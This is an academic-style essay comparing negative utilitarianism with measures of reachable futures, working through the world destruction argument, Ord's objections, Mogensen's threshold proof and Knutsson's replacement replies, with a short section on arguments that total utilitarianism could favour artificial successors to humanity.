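# Negative utilitarianism, extinction and the measure of reachable futures

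## The terms and an example with four possible worlds

Negative utilitarianism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness. On the total view, the more familiar utilitarian position, the value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering. On the strict form of negative utilitarianism, happiness has no weight, and the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. A world without sentient life contains no suffering, so on the strict view no outcome is better than one in which all sentient life has ended painlessly.

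Other theories score a situation higher the more futures it leaves open, counting only futures in which sentient life continues. We call any such theory a futures measure. The idea has some appeal even to people who would not base a whole theory on it. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes "viatopia", a condition from which a society could steer itself towards very good outcomes without yet knowing what those are. The features it lists for viatopia include many possible futures still being open, low existential risk and thoughtful decision-making. Extinction leaves open no future with sentient life, so it scores zero, which is the lowest possible score because a futures measure has no negative scores.

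Both theories therefore give extinction a score of zero, which is the highest possible score for negative utilitarianism and the lowest for a futures measure. Whether the theories disagree as completely as this suggests depends on several details that the word "extinction" and the number zero tend to obscure.

### Ranking outcomes and choosing acts

Philosophers call a ranking of outcomes from better to worse an axiology. An axiology alone does not determine what anyone ought to do. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, states negative utilitarianism as an axiology on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains a greater sum of ill-being, his word for the negative side of welfare. He assumes that such a ranking has some bearing on what we ought to do, and leaves open that other considerations, perhaps including a prohibition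 on killing, do too.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) uses a criterion on which an act is right if and only if it leaves no more total negative well-being than any alternative open to the agent would. This criterion leaves no room for a separate prohibition, so if killing everyone would leave less suffering than any alternative, it is the only right act. The world destruction argument is the objection that negative utilitarianism makes it a duty to end all sentient life if one could. The objection needs a criterion of this sort because the ranking alone does not imply that duty.

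A person can believe that an empty world would be better and still refuse to bring one about by force. In a separate essay, Knutsson says it is fine to argue that humans ought to stop procreating and so die out, but he rules out violence. On the lexical threshold view, no amount of well-being can outweigh suffering beyond a certain depth. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *comments on the weight of suffering*, a reply to another paper by Mogensen, argues that someone who holds this view need not find extinction desirable all things considered, because the view is only part of an axiology and can be combined with other principles about value.

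Strict negative utilitarianism leaves less room for additions. It already ranks every pair of outcomes that differ in suffering, so an added principle could only break ties. For example, a world full of happiness and free of suffering is exactly as good on the strict view as an empty one, because neither contains any suffering. Mogensen notes that one could break such ties in favour of the outcome with more well-being. The happy world would then be better than extinction, though happiness would no longer have quite zero weight.

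The distinction between ranking and acting also applies to a measure of reachable futures. One can use it to compare situations or give it to an agent as the quantity to maximise. Someone can think that open futures are good without agreeing that anybody may do whatever it takes to multiply them.

### What has to end, and how

In most of the literature, "extinction" means human extinction, which could happen without the end of all sentient life. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic that kills every human. It would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because genetic distance makes it hard for a pathogen to pass between species. Non-human animals make up the vast majority of the beings whose welfare counts. He concludes that negative utilitarianism does not obviously favour human extinction, except as part of an event that also kills every other being whose welfare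 counts.

Human extinction does not score zero on a futures measure either. If fish and birds live on, futures with sentient life remain, so the score stays above zero. Even the end of all sentient life on Earth may not bring either theory's score to zero. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) notes that, on leading cosmological theories, the universe is so large that it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. If it does, both suffering and open futures would remain elsewhere. From here on, "extinction" means the end of all sentient life everywhere, unless the text refers only to humans.

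One advantage of defining extinction as the end of sentient life is that we do not have to decide what counts as humanity surviving. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of people and psychologically much like us, and asks whether humanity would have gone extinct. The answer does not affect the comparison of these two theories, because sentient life continues if those minds can feel.

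Under negative utilitarianism, the manner of the ending matters as well. A war or plague that killed everyone would cause enormous suffering, which is part of the outcome, so the total is zero only if the process of extinction adds nothing to it. A futures measure depends only on the state that follows, which is the same after a violent end as after a painless one. The measure is zero in both cases because no live future remains.

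### Measures and reachable sets

A *live future* is a possible course of events in which sentient life continues. The *reachable set* of a situation is the set of all live futures that can still follow from it. A futures measure scores a situation by the size of this set. "Size" needs some care here because it can be defined in more than one way.

In mathematics, a *measure* is a rule that assigns sets a size of zero or more. The empty set, which has nothing in it, has size zero, and the combined size of sets that do not overlap is the sum of their sizes. Length is one example. On a line marked in metres, the stretch from 0 to 3 has length 3 and the stretch from 5 to 7 has length 2, so together they have length 5. Counting is also a measure. A set of three apples and a separate set of two make a set of five.

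A single point on the line has length zero, because it fits inside a stretch of any positive length, however short. Suppose that a device picks a place between 0 and 1 at random, with equal chances for stretches of equal length. It will pick some point, even though the probability of picking that exact point was zero. So a set of *measure zero* need not be empty, and picking a point in it need not be impossible. The empty set also has length zero, but counting distinguishes it from a single point, since the point counts as one and the empty set as none.

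This matters for extinction because a world can score zero even when it has a live future. If the possible futures lay along a line and we measured them by length, a world with exactly one live future would score zero, the same as a world with none. The example below avoids this confusion by counting the futures instead.

In the mathematics of random processes, an *absorbing state* is one that, once entered, is never left. In a simple model of an animal population, zero is absorbing because without animals there are no births. Extinction, as used here, is absorbing on the assumption that sentient life does not arise again. An absorbing state can be good or bad, and a civilisation might never leave a condition in which everyone flourishes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the related idea of lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state, or the pull of a state, that it is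 extremely unlikely ever to leave. Its examples include institutions that enforce themselves indefinitely, which could be a disaster or not depending on the institutions.

### Four worlds

The following four worlds are invented, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow. They share one past and differ in what can come next, so every score covers only the future. Within each world, the live futures differ in their events but all contain the same amount of suffering and the same amount of happiness. Only one of them will happen, and the figures give what it will contain, whichever it is. Nobody needs to know the probabilities or multiply by the number of futures.

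The garden has 16 live futures, each with suffering 2 and happiness 10. Life there is good, and much is undecided. The settled good world has one live future, with suffering 1 and happiness 20. Life there is better than in the garden, but its course is fixed. The open hell has 64 live futures, each with suffering 100 and no happiness. Its possible histories vary greatly, but all are terrible. Extinction, which is immediate and painless in this example, has no live futures, suffering or happiness.

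Under strict negative utilitarianism, a world's score is its suffering with a minus sign, so higher scores are better, as in the other two columns.

| World | Strict negative utilitarianism | Total view | Plain count of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | −2 (third) | 8 (second) | 16 (second) |
| Settled good world | −1 (second) | 19 (first) | 1 (third) |
| Open hell | −100 (last) | −100 (last) | 64 (first) |
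| Extinction | 0 (first) | 0 (third) | 0 (last) |

Strict negative utilitarianism and the count of futures rank the four worlds in exactly opposite orders. This is partly due to the numbers chosen for the example, in which suffering and openness both increase from extinction to the settled world, then the garden, then the hell. If the garden contained suffering of 0.5 instead of 2, strict negative utilitarianism would rank it above the settled world, and the two orders would no longer be exact opposites.

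Extinction would keep its place on both scales whatever other worlds we added. Suffering cannot fall below zero, so the negative utilitarian score cannot rise above zero, and extinction stays at the top of that scale, perhaps tied with a happy world free of suffering. The count of live futures cannot fall below zero either, and any world with even one live future outscores a world with none, so extinction stays alone at the bottom of that scale.

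On the total view, extinction has a value of zero, which lies between the values of the good and bad worlds. Whether it is a loss or a relief, and how large, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Extinction is 19 worse than the settled good world, 8 worse than the garden and 100 better than the open hell. Mogensen warns that it is easy to choose the wrong alternative. If we imagine the same catastrophe striking a little later, extinction never seems much of a loss. He suggests that we instead imagine its cause removed as completely as possible.

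Extinction's rank on the strict view depends on its being painless. If the last beings suffer 1.5 as they die, extinction scores −1.5, which is below the settled good world but still above the garden. If they suffer 5, extinction falls below the garden too. Its count of futures is zero in every case.

### Zero as a convention

Recent work on the value of the long-term future also puts extinction at zero. MacAskill uses the phrase "roughly zero-value futures" for human extinction and for a takeover by AI systems that do not share human values. Forethought treats existential catastrophe in general as having near-zero value, including cases where people survive, for instance under a permanent totalitarian regime. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which guaranteed extinction has the value 0 and a guaranteed "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go,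 has the value 1. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor taking its place.

Their zero is a reference point for comparing gambles. They define a very good future as more than twice as good as another future if and only if an even chance of the very good future or near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. In the four-world example, a coin toss between the settled good world and extinction is worth 9.5 on the total view, while a guaranteed garden is worth 8. Someone who accepts the total view and maximises expected value should therefore take the toss.

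Placing extinction at 0 does not make it neutral in any deeper sense. Moorhouse and MacAskill call their choice of scale arbitrary, since multiplying all the values by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves every comparison unchanged. Adding 100 to each score in the total-view column gives the open hell 0 and extinction 100, but extinction still ranks third. The moral content lies in which outcomes rank above extinction and which rank below it. In a table that compares three utilitarian views, they keep extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They put the worst feasible future at −1 on two of the views and at −10,000 on the third, which caps the good a future can contain but not the bad.

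They also remark that the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism as such a ceiling is lowered. In the example with four worlds, suppose happiness counts only up to a cap and suffering is subtracted in full. Extinction scores 0 whatever the cap. With a cap of 5, the settled good world scores 4 and the garden 3, both above extinction. With a cap of 1.5, they score 0.5 and −0.5, and extinction moves up to second place. With a cap of zero, they score −1 and −2, and extinction ranks first.

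We don't have the same freedom to change the numbers in a futures measure. If we added 100 to every score in the last column, the empty set would have size 100, and the rule would no longer be a measure. The zero in that column follows from the definition of a measure and from our decision to count only futures in which somebody is alive to feel anything.

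## How negative utilitarianism leads to extinction, and in which versions

### Popper's principle and the first objections

Negative utilitarianism goes back to an endnote in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which lists what he thought were the most important principles of humanitarian and egalitarian ethics. One is to replace the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", or more fully "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Popper proposed this as one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". His list also includes tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, and the fight against tyranny by protecting the other principles through laws instead of relying on the goodwill of rulers.

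Popper thought that a person in pain has a claim on our help, while a person who is doing well has no similar claim to be made happier. He denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially when the pain is one person's and the pleasure another's. He also feared that aiming to maximise happiness would tend to produce a benevolent dictatorship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that he expected people to agree more easily about misery, which they know from experience, than about new kinds of happiness.

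That entry also credits Popper with the name "negative utilitarianism", but the name comes from R. N. Smart's two-page reply to him, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought it obvious that using the weapon would be wicked. He argued that the same reasoning implies that a painless murder would benefit the victim, and so would a somewhat painful one, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people outweigh the brief pain of a stabbing.

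Smart conceded that Popper's other two principles might forbid using the weapon, since a world-exploder could count as intolerant or tyrannical. But he did not think these principles were basic in the way that minimising suffering is. He argued that we can justify resistance to tyranny by the misery it causes in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer that misery after the world ended. If the principles did stand on their own, he added, anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously should let it override them. This last step is a weak criticism of Popper, because someone can hold three principles without letting any of them override the others.

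Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), reports that Popper, in a later reply, accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action. Popper said he had meant minimising suffering only as a rule of thumb for public policy. R. N. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, repeated the argument against negative utilitarianism in a 1973 book. But in a 1989 paper, also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, he wrote that charity should stop us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

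The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in 1955. According to Knutsson, Hedenius directed it against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance some evils. That view is close to the lexical threshold view, whereas R. N. Smart was attacking a strict rule of minimising suffering. The worry about extinction therefore did not begin with the strict form, and giving happiness some weight is not enough to remove it.

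In a footnote, R. N. Smart mentioned another possible reason against using the weapon, which is that conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it. He thought the metaphysics behind this feeling was odd and did not pursue the idea. A futures measure gives weight to a similar idea, since it counts futures with sentient life whether or not that life is happy.

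### The argument in four premises

We can write the world destruction argument as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Only suffering counts, so one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains less suffering.
2. A world without sentient life contains no suffering.
3. Every other available world contains some suffering.
4. One ought to bring about the best available outcome.

Therefore anyone who could painlessly end all sentient life ought to do so.

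The first three premises imply that extinction is the best available outcome, and the fourth makes it a duty to bring extinction about. Premise 3 is a factual claim. If people could abolish suffering and go on living, the strict view would permit ending the world but not require it.

The conclusion specifies a painless end, but strict negative utilitarianism requires only that the killing cause less suffering than it prevents. Ord thinks that even violent means would meet this condition, because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. R. N. Smart's weapon kills only humans, so it would not produce the empty world of premise 2. He mentions animals only near the end of his paper, where he suggests that the world-exploder would be their saviour too.

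Other versions of negative utilitarianism change one or more of the premises.

| Version | Premises changed | Does a duty to end all sentient life follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Always, as long as premise 3 is true |
| Lexical | 1, but only where suffering is equal | Always, as long as premise 3 is true |
| Weak | 1 | Sometimes, if weighted suffering exceeds happiness in every alternative |
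| Lexical threshold | 1 | Sometimes, if every alternative contains suffering beyond the threshold |
| Negative preference, total | 1 and 2 | Sometimes, if later frustrations exceed those caused by the killing |
| Negative preference, average | 1 and 2 | Not while people want to live |
| Need-based | 1 and 4 | Not while humanity accepts its continued existence |

### One pinprick

Ord describes a utopia in which nobody will ever suffer, except that one person will prick a thumb on a rose thorn. For that person, the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. Under strict negative utilitarianism, this world is still worse than an empty one. Under this view, someone who could painlessly end the world before the accident would have a duty to do so if there were no gentler way to prevent the accident.

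Ord's main objection to strict negative utilitarianism, which he calls "absolute", concerns a case with no suffering, not even a pinprick. Suppose that a utopia without suffering is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You can prevent this without giving anything up. On the strict view it doesn't matter whether you do, since neither outcome contains suffering.

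The lexical form avoids this result because it adds the rule that happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. But the tie-breaker makes no difference to the world destruction argument when premise 3 is true, because an empty world contains less suffering than a world with any suffering at all. If even one person in utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn, the lexical view again ranks extinction above utopia. It also implies that we ought to reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if this would prevent the prick. Ord points out that this would be far worse for everyone, including the person who would have been pricked.

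Chao (2012), in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, replies to the closely related objection that a negative utilitarian must prefer that the world had never existed, even if the only pain in its history were a paper cut. Chao answers that this presupposes somebody who evaluates existence without existing, which is impossible, and that nobody would have missed the world if it had never existed.

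Nobody would have missed it, but one can judge a possible world without living in it. Negative utilitarians do this themselves when they say that an empty world would be better because it contains no suffering. If Chao's reply ruled out the critic's comparison, it would also rule out the negative utilitarians' own.

### Suffering that merely weighs more

In the weak form, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. The simplest version uses a fixed exchange rate. The garden from the earlier example, with 2 units of suffering and 10 of happiness, would be worse than extinction only if a unit of suffering weighed more than five units of happiness. The utopia with one pinprick is better than extinction at any remotely ordinary rate. Whether extinction is best therefore depends on the rate and on what the future will contain. Ord notes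 that some people who believe suffering outweighs happiness in most human lives are classical utilitarians with a pessimistic view of the facts.

Ord also doubts that the weak form is coherent. To say that suffering counts for more than happiness, we need a scale that tells us when amounts of the two are equal. One option is to define the units by their moral importance, but then a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness matter equally by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. The other is to define them by how much they affect a person's well-being. Ord accepts that this is coherent but argues that it leads to a worse problem.

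Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, and that the exchange would make each person's life go better. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the exchange has a moral value of 10 minus 15, or −5, and we ought to prevent it. For any rate above one to one, we can construct an exchange that is good for everybody but counts as morally bad. Ord calls this the worse-for-everyone argument and uses it against all forms of negative utilitarianism. People put up with discomfort at the gym, or stay hungry to see the end of a film, because they think it worthwhile, and he finds it absurd that we should have to stop them.

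He also concludes that, on any version that gives the average human life a negative value, a mother's early death would be very good in itself, roughly as good as removing all the suffering from the rest of her life. On these versions, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, defends excluding happiness on the grounds that it is callous to put some people's happiness above the suffering of others. This doesn't address Ord's case, in which the person who suffers is also the one who gains. But it suggests a more limited position: one could let people balance good and bad within their own lives and deny only that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure suggests a similar position.

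### From populations to a threshold

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a limited form of the lexical threshold view from principles about populations, without claiming that we should accept it. He assigns each life a lifetime welfare level, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is not. On this view, some level is so low that adding even one life at that level makes the outcome worse, no matter how many happy lives we add with it or how happy they are.

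This version avoids the worse-for-everyone argument because its threshold applies only to lives that are terrible as a whole. Someone who gains 10 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering ends up with a higher lifetime level, and the view does not count that as worse.

The derivation's three structural assumptions are completeness, transitivity and separability. Completeness means that, of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Separability means that adding the same group of people to two populations does not change which is better.

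It also needs two moral premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are almost but not quite worth living. Denying this moves us towards the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's formulation, some vast population of lousy lives would be even worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. The second premise is that however many happy lives we add, the addition as a whole is for the worse if it includes enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only lousy.

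The proof then goes as follows.

1. A single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives. Suppose it were not. By completeness, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say 1,000. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 lousy lives, three as good as 3,000, and so on. Continuing in this way, we would find that any number of tortured lives is at least as good as some number of lousy ones, which contradicts the first moral premise.
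2. Take any existing population and any group of happy lives. By the second moral premise, there is some number of lousy lives such that adding them together with the happy lives makes the outcome worse than adding nobody.
3. Replace those lousy lives with one tortured life. By step 1 and separability, this makes the outcome worse still.
4. By transitivity, adding the happy lives and the one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

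On the threshold view, if the future will contain even one such tortured life, it would be better if nobody ever came to exist again. Mogensen regards this apparent support for extinction as the view's greatest drawback, but he thinks the objection is weaker here than against strict negative utilitarianism. We could set the threshold so low that we are unsure whether anyone will ever live a life that horrible, though he admits that such versions may be of only theoretical interest. The threshold view also lacks premise 4, so it allows for other reasons to preserve humanity, such as those given by the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick.

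The threshold is hard to avoid by giving up the structural assumptions. Mogensen cannot take the rejection of transitivity seriously. Without separability, the value of having children could depend on how well people lived in times and places we cannot affect. Parfit objected to such theories on the grounds that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

Completeness is easier to reject, since perhaps some populations are neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as one another. But only step 1 needs it. The other steps still show that some larger number of tortured lives cannot be outweighed. Even if that number is as high as Mulgan's ten billion, it is only one in a billion billion of the expected number of future people, which an estimate cited by Mogensen puts at 10^28.

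### Where the premises can give way

Ord's argument against thresholds bears on the first moral premise. It starts from a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the next one down, then the agony of a million people is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick. So unless there is a limit to how much value happiness can add, some larger amount outweighs the agony.

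Someone who believes in a threshold must therefore accept a jump somewhere. One of two nearly identical pains could be infinitely worse than the other, or adding one more pinprick could at some point make things infinitely worse. Or further happiness could at some point stop adding any value. Ord finds all these options very unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

The same reasoning applies to whole lives. If no jump in badness separates tortured lives from lousy ones, then sufficiently many lousy lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, which is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. The argument against a threshold therefore has an unwelcome implication, though a classical utilitarian such as Ord has to accept it anyway. Mogensen adds nothing new on whether the conclusion is repugnant, but suggests that his proof may be a reason to accept it.

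One could instead say that the tortured population and a very large lousy one are incomparable. Mogensen shows that even then, the immediate end of all sentient life would be *not worse* than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however many people flourish in that future. Extinction would no longer be an improvement, but most people would want to say that it is worse than such a future.

The second moral premise has received less attention. One can reject it by holding that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of lousy lives. Mogensen describes such a theory, lexical total utilitarianism. It gives each life two numbers, the first for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second for more trivial goods and bads. In the simplest version, we add up each number across all lives and compare the first totals, using the second only to break ties.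 Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a lousy life (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion lousy ones add up to (1, −1 trillion), which is better than (0, 0), the score for adding nobody. If a tortured life scores (−5, 0), six excellent lives outweigh it. Whether extinction is good or bad then depends on the balance of the deeper goods and evils.

This premise may affect how we judge the present world. US farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and enormous numbers of wild animals die soon after they are born. Mogensen thinks it plausible that many of these lives fall just short of being worth living. If enough lousy lives can outweigh any number of good ones, these animals may be numerous enough to make the world bad on balance. If not, an optimist can argue that the best human lives outweigh theirs.

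Some philosophers find the threshold view plausible even without the proof. In a story by Ursula Le Guin, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens walk away when they learn of it. Jamie Mayerfeld suggests that our sympathy with those who leave supports the idea that no amount of happiness can compensate for some instances of suffering. Mogensen thinks we are responding to the wrong done to the child. He imagines a case in which the child lives in a distant country and the city does not benefit from her pain, but rescuing her would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too small to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld says his intuition about this sort of case persists even when nobody uses the suffering as a means. The disagreement seems to rest on conflicting intuitions, which leaves the proof as the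 better argument for a threshold.

### Preferences instead of suffering

Other defenders change what counts as bad. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Various versions of negative utilitarianism"), found no version based on pleasure and pain satisfactory. He thought two versions based on preferences deserved more study, though they did not differ fundamentally from classical utilitarianism.

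Chao develops a version of negative utilitarianism that aims to minimise the frustration of preferences. In his example, somebody painlessly kills a hermit whom nobody knows. Nobody suffers, but the killing frustrates the hermit's preference to go on living. An instant and painless end of the world would likewise frustrate billions of preferences to live, along with all the plans that depended on living. In terms of the four premises, an empty world may contain no frustration, but we cannot get there from a populated one without causing a great deal of it.

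The preference view also handles Ord's case in which everyone wants to accept some suffering for greater happiness, because preventing the exchange would frustrate that preference. On this view, a single pinprick is also no reason to kill the people in the utopia with the rose thorn if they want to go on living.

The implications for extinction depend on whether we add up frustrations or average them. Chao says that on the total version we should not kill existing people, because their preferences to live are typically stronger than the frustrations they would have if they lived. But this comparison leaves out the frustrations of later generations. Suppose that killing everyone now would add 5,000 units of frustration, and that each later generation would have 1,000. If more than five generations would otherwise follow, killing everyone would lead to a smaller total. The total version would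 then favour it, unless there were a less harmful way to prevent the later births.

Chao himself rejects the total form because it forbids us to create anyone whose preferences will not all be satisfied, which in practice rules out all births. If people obeyed this rule, humanity would die out within a lifetime without anybody being killed.

Chao prefers the average form, which aims to reduce frustration per person. It forbids killing people who want to live and allows births as long as the child's expected frustration is below the average, so it does not imply extinction. But if no child could be expected to have less frustration than the average living person, it would permit no further births, which would threaten humanity's survival even if life was good. The average form also cannot rank an empty world without an extra rule, because an average over no people is undefined. Chao limits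 his theory to people who exist or will necessarily exist, so it covers what we owe to them but not whether a world without anyone would be better.

### Needs and the deferral of conflicts

Häyry keeps the strict idea that only bad things count, but he recognises a need to direct one's own life as well as a need not to suffer. He treats the frustration of this need for self-direction as equally bad and as independent of suffering. He also gives up straightforward minimising. If we can reduce the frustration of some only by increasing that of others, he holds that we must defer the case and examine it with the help of other moral considerations. He accepts that this constraint takes his theory outside classical utilitarianism.

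When something frustrates a fundamental need of a person or group, the theory assigns duties according to whether they accept it and whether they can prevent it themselves. If they accept it, nobody has a duty to intervene. If they do not accept it but can prevent it themselves, doing so is prudent but not a moral duty. If they need help, others have a provisional duty to provide it. That duty stands unless helping would frustrate somebody else's fundamental needs, in which case the deferral rule applies.

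Häyry uses this procedure to answer a modern version of R. N. Smart's case, in which a person can make humankind disappear instantly by pushing a Big Red Button. In his view, continued existence frustrates people's needs, but humanity can collectively accept this. If it does, the procedure stops at the first answer, and the person has no duty to push the button. Häyry holds that individuals who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. He extends a similar protection to other animals. They do not decide to live as humans can, but they usually try to avoid death, and he thinks it safer to treat this as a will to survive.

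He still believes that humankind would be wise to choose extinction, since he knows of no other way to end suffering and frustration. In his view, dying out would be rational if everyone agreed to it, but it would not be a duty. He keeps much of the original judgment about which outcome is best but denies that it creates an obligation.

This answer depends on treating humanity as a single agent that can accept suffering on behalf of its members. But the people who will be born if humanity survives have not accepted anything. Häyry makes this point when he discusses having children. He counts the future child's needs against the parents' wish to reproduce, finds a strong provisional duty not to have children, and defers the final judgment. Humanity can only continue through such births, so if we count future people's needs in the same way when we consider the button, we should defer judgment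 there too. Whether there is a duty to push it would then depend on considerations that the theory leaves open.

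## Replies from defenders of negative utilitarianism

### Killing and replacing everyone

Many philosophers who use the world destruction argument prefer the total view or a similar view. Knutsson replies that the argument gives them no reason for this preference, because the total view also implies that killing everyone would be right in some situations. Dale Jamieson discussed an objection of this kind in 1984. The total view would seem to permit painlessly killing everyone alive if we could replace them with equally happy new people. Knutsson observes that philosophers have barely mentioned this replacement argument since then, though they still cite the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism.

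He sets out five cases, two for negative utilitarianism and three for the total view, which he calls traditional utilitarianism.

| Case | What someone can do | Theory that approves |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative utilitarianism |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative utilitarianism |
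| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when future suffering would exceed future happiness | Total view |
| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, who have more well-being in total | Total view |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill and replace everyone in a paradise without any suffering, for a gain in total well-being | Total view |

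In the last two cases the gain can be very small.

The garden from the earlier example, with suffering of 2 and happiness of 10, shows how the theories compare. Suppose someone can leave it alone, painlessly kill everyone in it, or kill them and create a larger population with suffering of 20 and happiness of 60.

| Option | Strict negative utilitarianism | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the garden alone | −2 | 8 |
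| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | −20 | 40 |

Both negative utilitarianism and the total view imply that the garden's inhabitants should be killed. If nobody could create the new population, only negative utilitarianism would imply this. If killing the inhabitants would inevitably bring the new population into existence, only the total view would.

A defender of the total view might answer that it requires killing everyone in fewer situations than strict negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that "fewer" is unclear until somebody specifies how to count possible situations. But we can compare the theories' conditions without counting. Strict negative utilitarianism requires killing everyone if there is a painless weapon and the future would contain even a little suffering. The total view requires it only if there is such a weapon and either the future would be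 bad on balance or we could create replacements who are better off.

Knutsson doubts that this matters much in practice. He thinks artificial intelligence is one of the more feasible causes of human extinction and might well create many new sentient beings afterwards. He guesses that killing without replacement is about as likely to become the best act for a negative utilitarian as killing with replacement is for a traditional utilitarian, but he does not claim to settle the question.

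A sixth case, not on Knutsson's list, counts against negative utilitarianism. In a paradise where no one suffers and no one could replace the inhabitants, killing everyone painlessly would leave no suffering, and so would letting them live. Knutsson's criterion therefore permits the killing, even though it achieves nothing, while the total view forbids it.

Knutsson's strongest argument for negative utilitarianism is about the purpose of the killing. Killing to prevent something worse seems to him one of the least objectionable kinds, as in putting down injured animals, a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder, or killing in war to prevent more violence. Creating extra happiness does not seem to him to justify so serious an act. The argument has some force, but his examples differ from killing everyone in a near-paradise. The injured animal benefits from its death,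 and the officer shoots an attacker, whereas most people in Paradise with Suffering are neither in agony nor a threat to anyone.

### Artificial successors

Sentient machines like those of Suboptimal Earth now appear in arguments about actual policy. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that total utilitarianism could imply that AI systems should replace humanity. If such systems were sentient, could feel more pleasure than humans for the same energy, and could exist in far greater numbers, then giving them all the resources would maximize total well-being. The commentary cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise in which they receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

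The commentary also claims that many influential people in AI companies lean towards utilitarianism and might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of future well-being. It names people with links to the effective altruism movement and cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Social links are weak evidence of what anyone would do, and the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also acknowledges that there is no conclusive proof that AI is sentient.

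The philosophical charge doesn't depend on these claims about people. Given the assumptions about machine well-being, the total view ranks a world of blissful machines above ours. This supports Knutsson's comparison, and the critics of utilitarianism who make the point have no evident interest in defending its negative form. Strict negative utilitarianism gives no reason to create the machines, even if they would never suffer.

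Some utilitarians have welcomed the idea of other beings succeeding humanity. In a newspaper article that Knutsson translates, Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines wiser and happier beings spreading through space and asks why we would not step down in their favour. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have in mind a peaceful and gradual replacement.

### How far the comparison helps

Knutsson also argues that the disappearance of what now exists on Earth would not be much of a loss, because sentient beings fare terribly overall. He cites two experts who rated the lives of US farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. F. Bailey Norwood rated the lives of chickens raised for meat at 3, while Sara Shields rated them at −8. They agreed more closely on caged laying hens, which Norwood rated at −8 and Shields at −7. Knutsson thinks Norwood's scores in particular are too optimistic, and that wild animals generally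 fare badly too.

If he is right about the facts, the total view may also favour elimination. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space with its animals. The future's value was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives insects more weight. They stress that other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result. So a total utilitarian who expects the future to resemble the present might favour extinction because of how they weigh insects.

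Knutsson goes further and denies that positive well-being exists. He says he has never noticed an experience of his own that deserved to count as better than neutral, and that his main feeling after major accomplishments has been relief. If this is true of everyone, the total view and strict negative utilitarianism are equivalent, because there is no happiness to weigh against suffering. But most people would say they have had good experiences. Knutsson thinks the disagreement is ultimately about how it is appropriate to describe an experience, and is unsure what more one can say.

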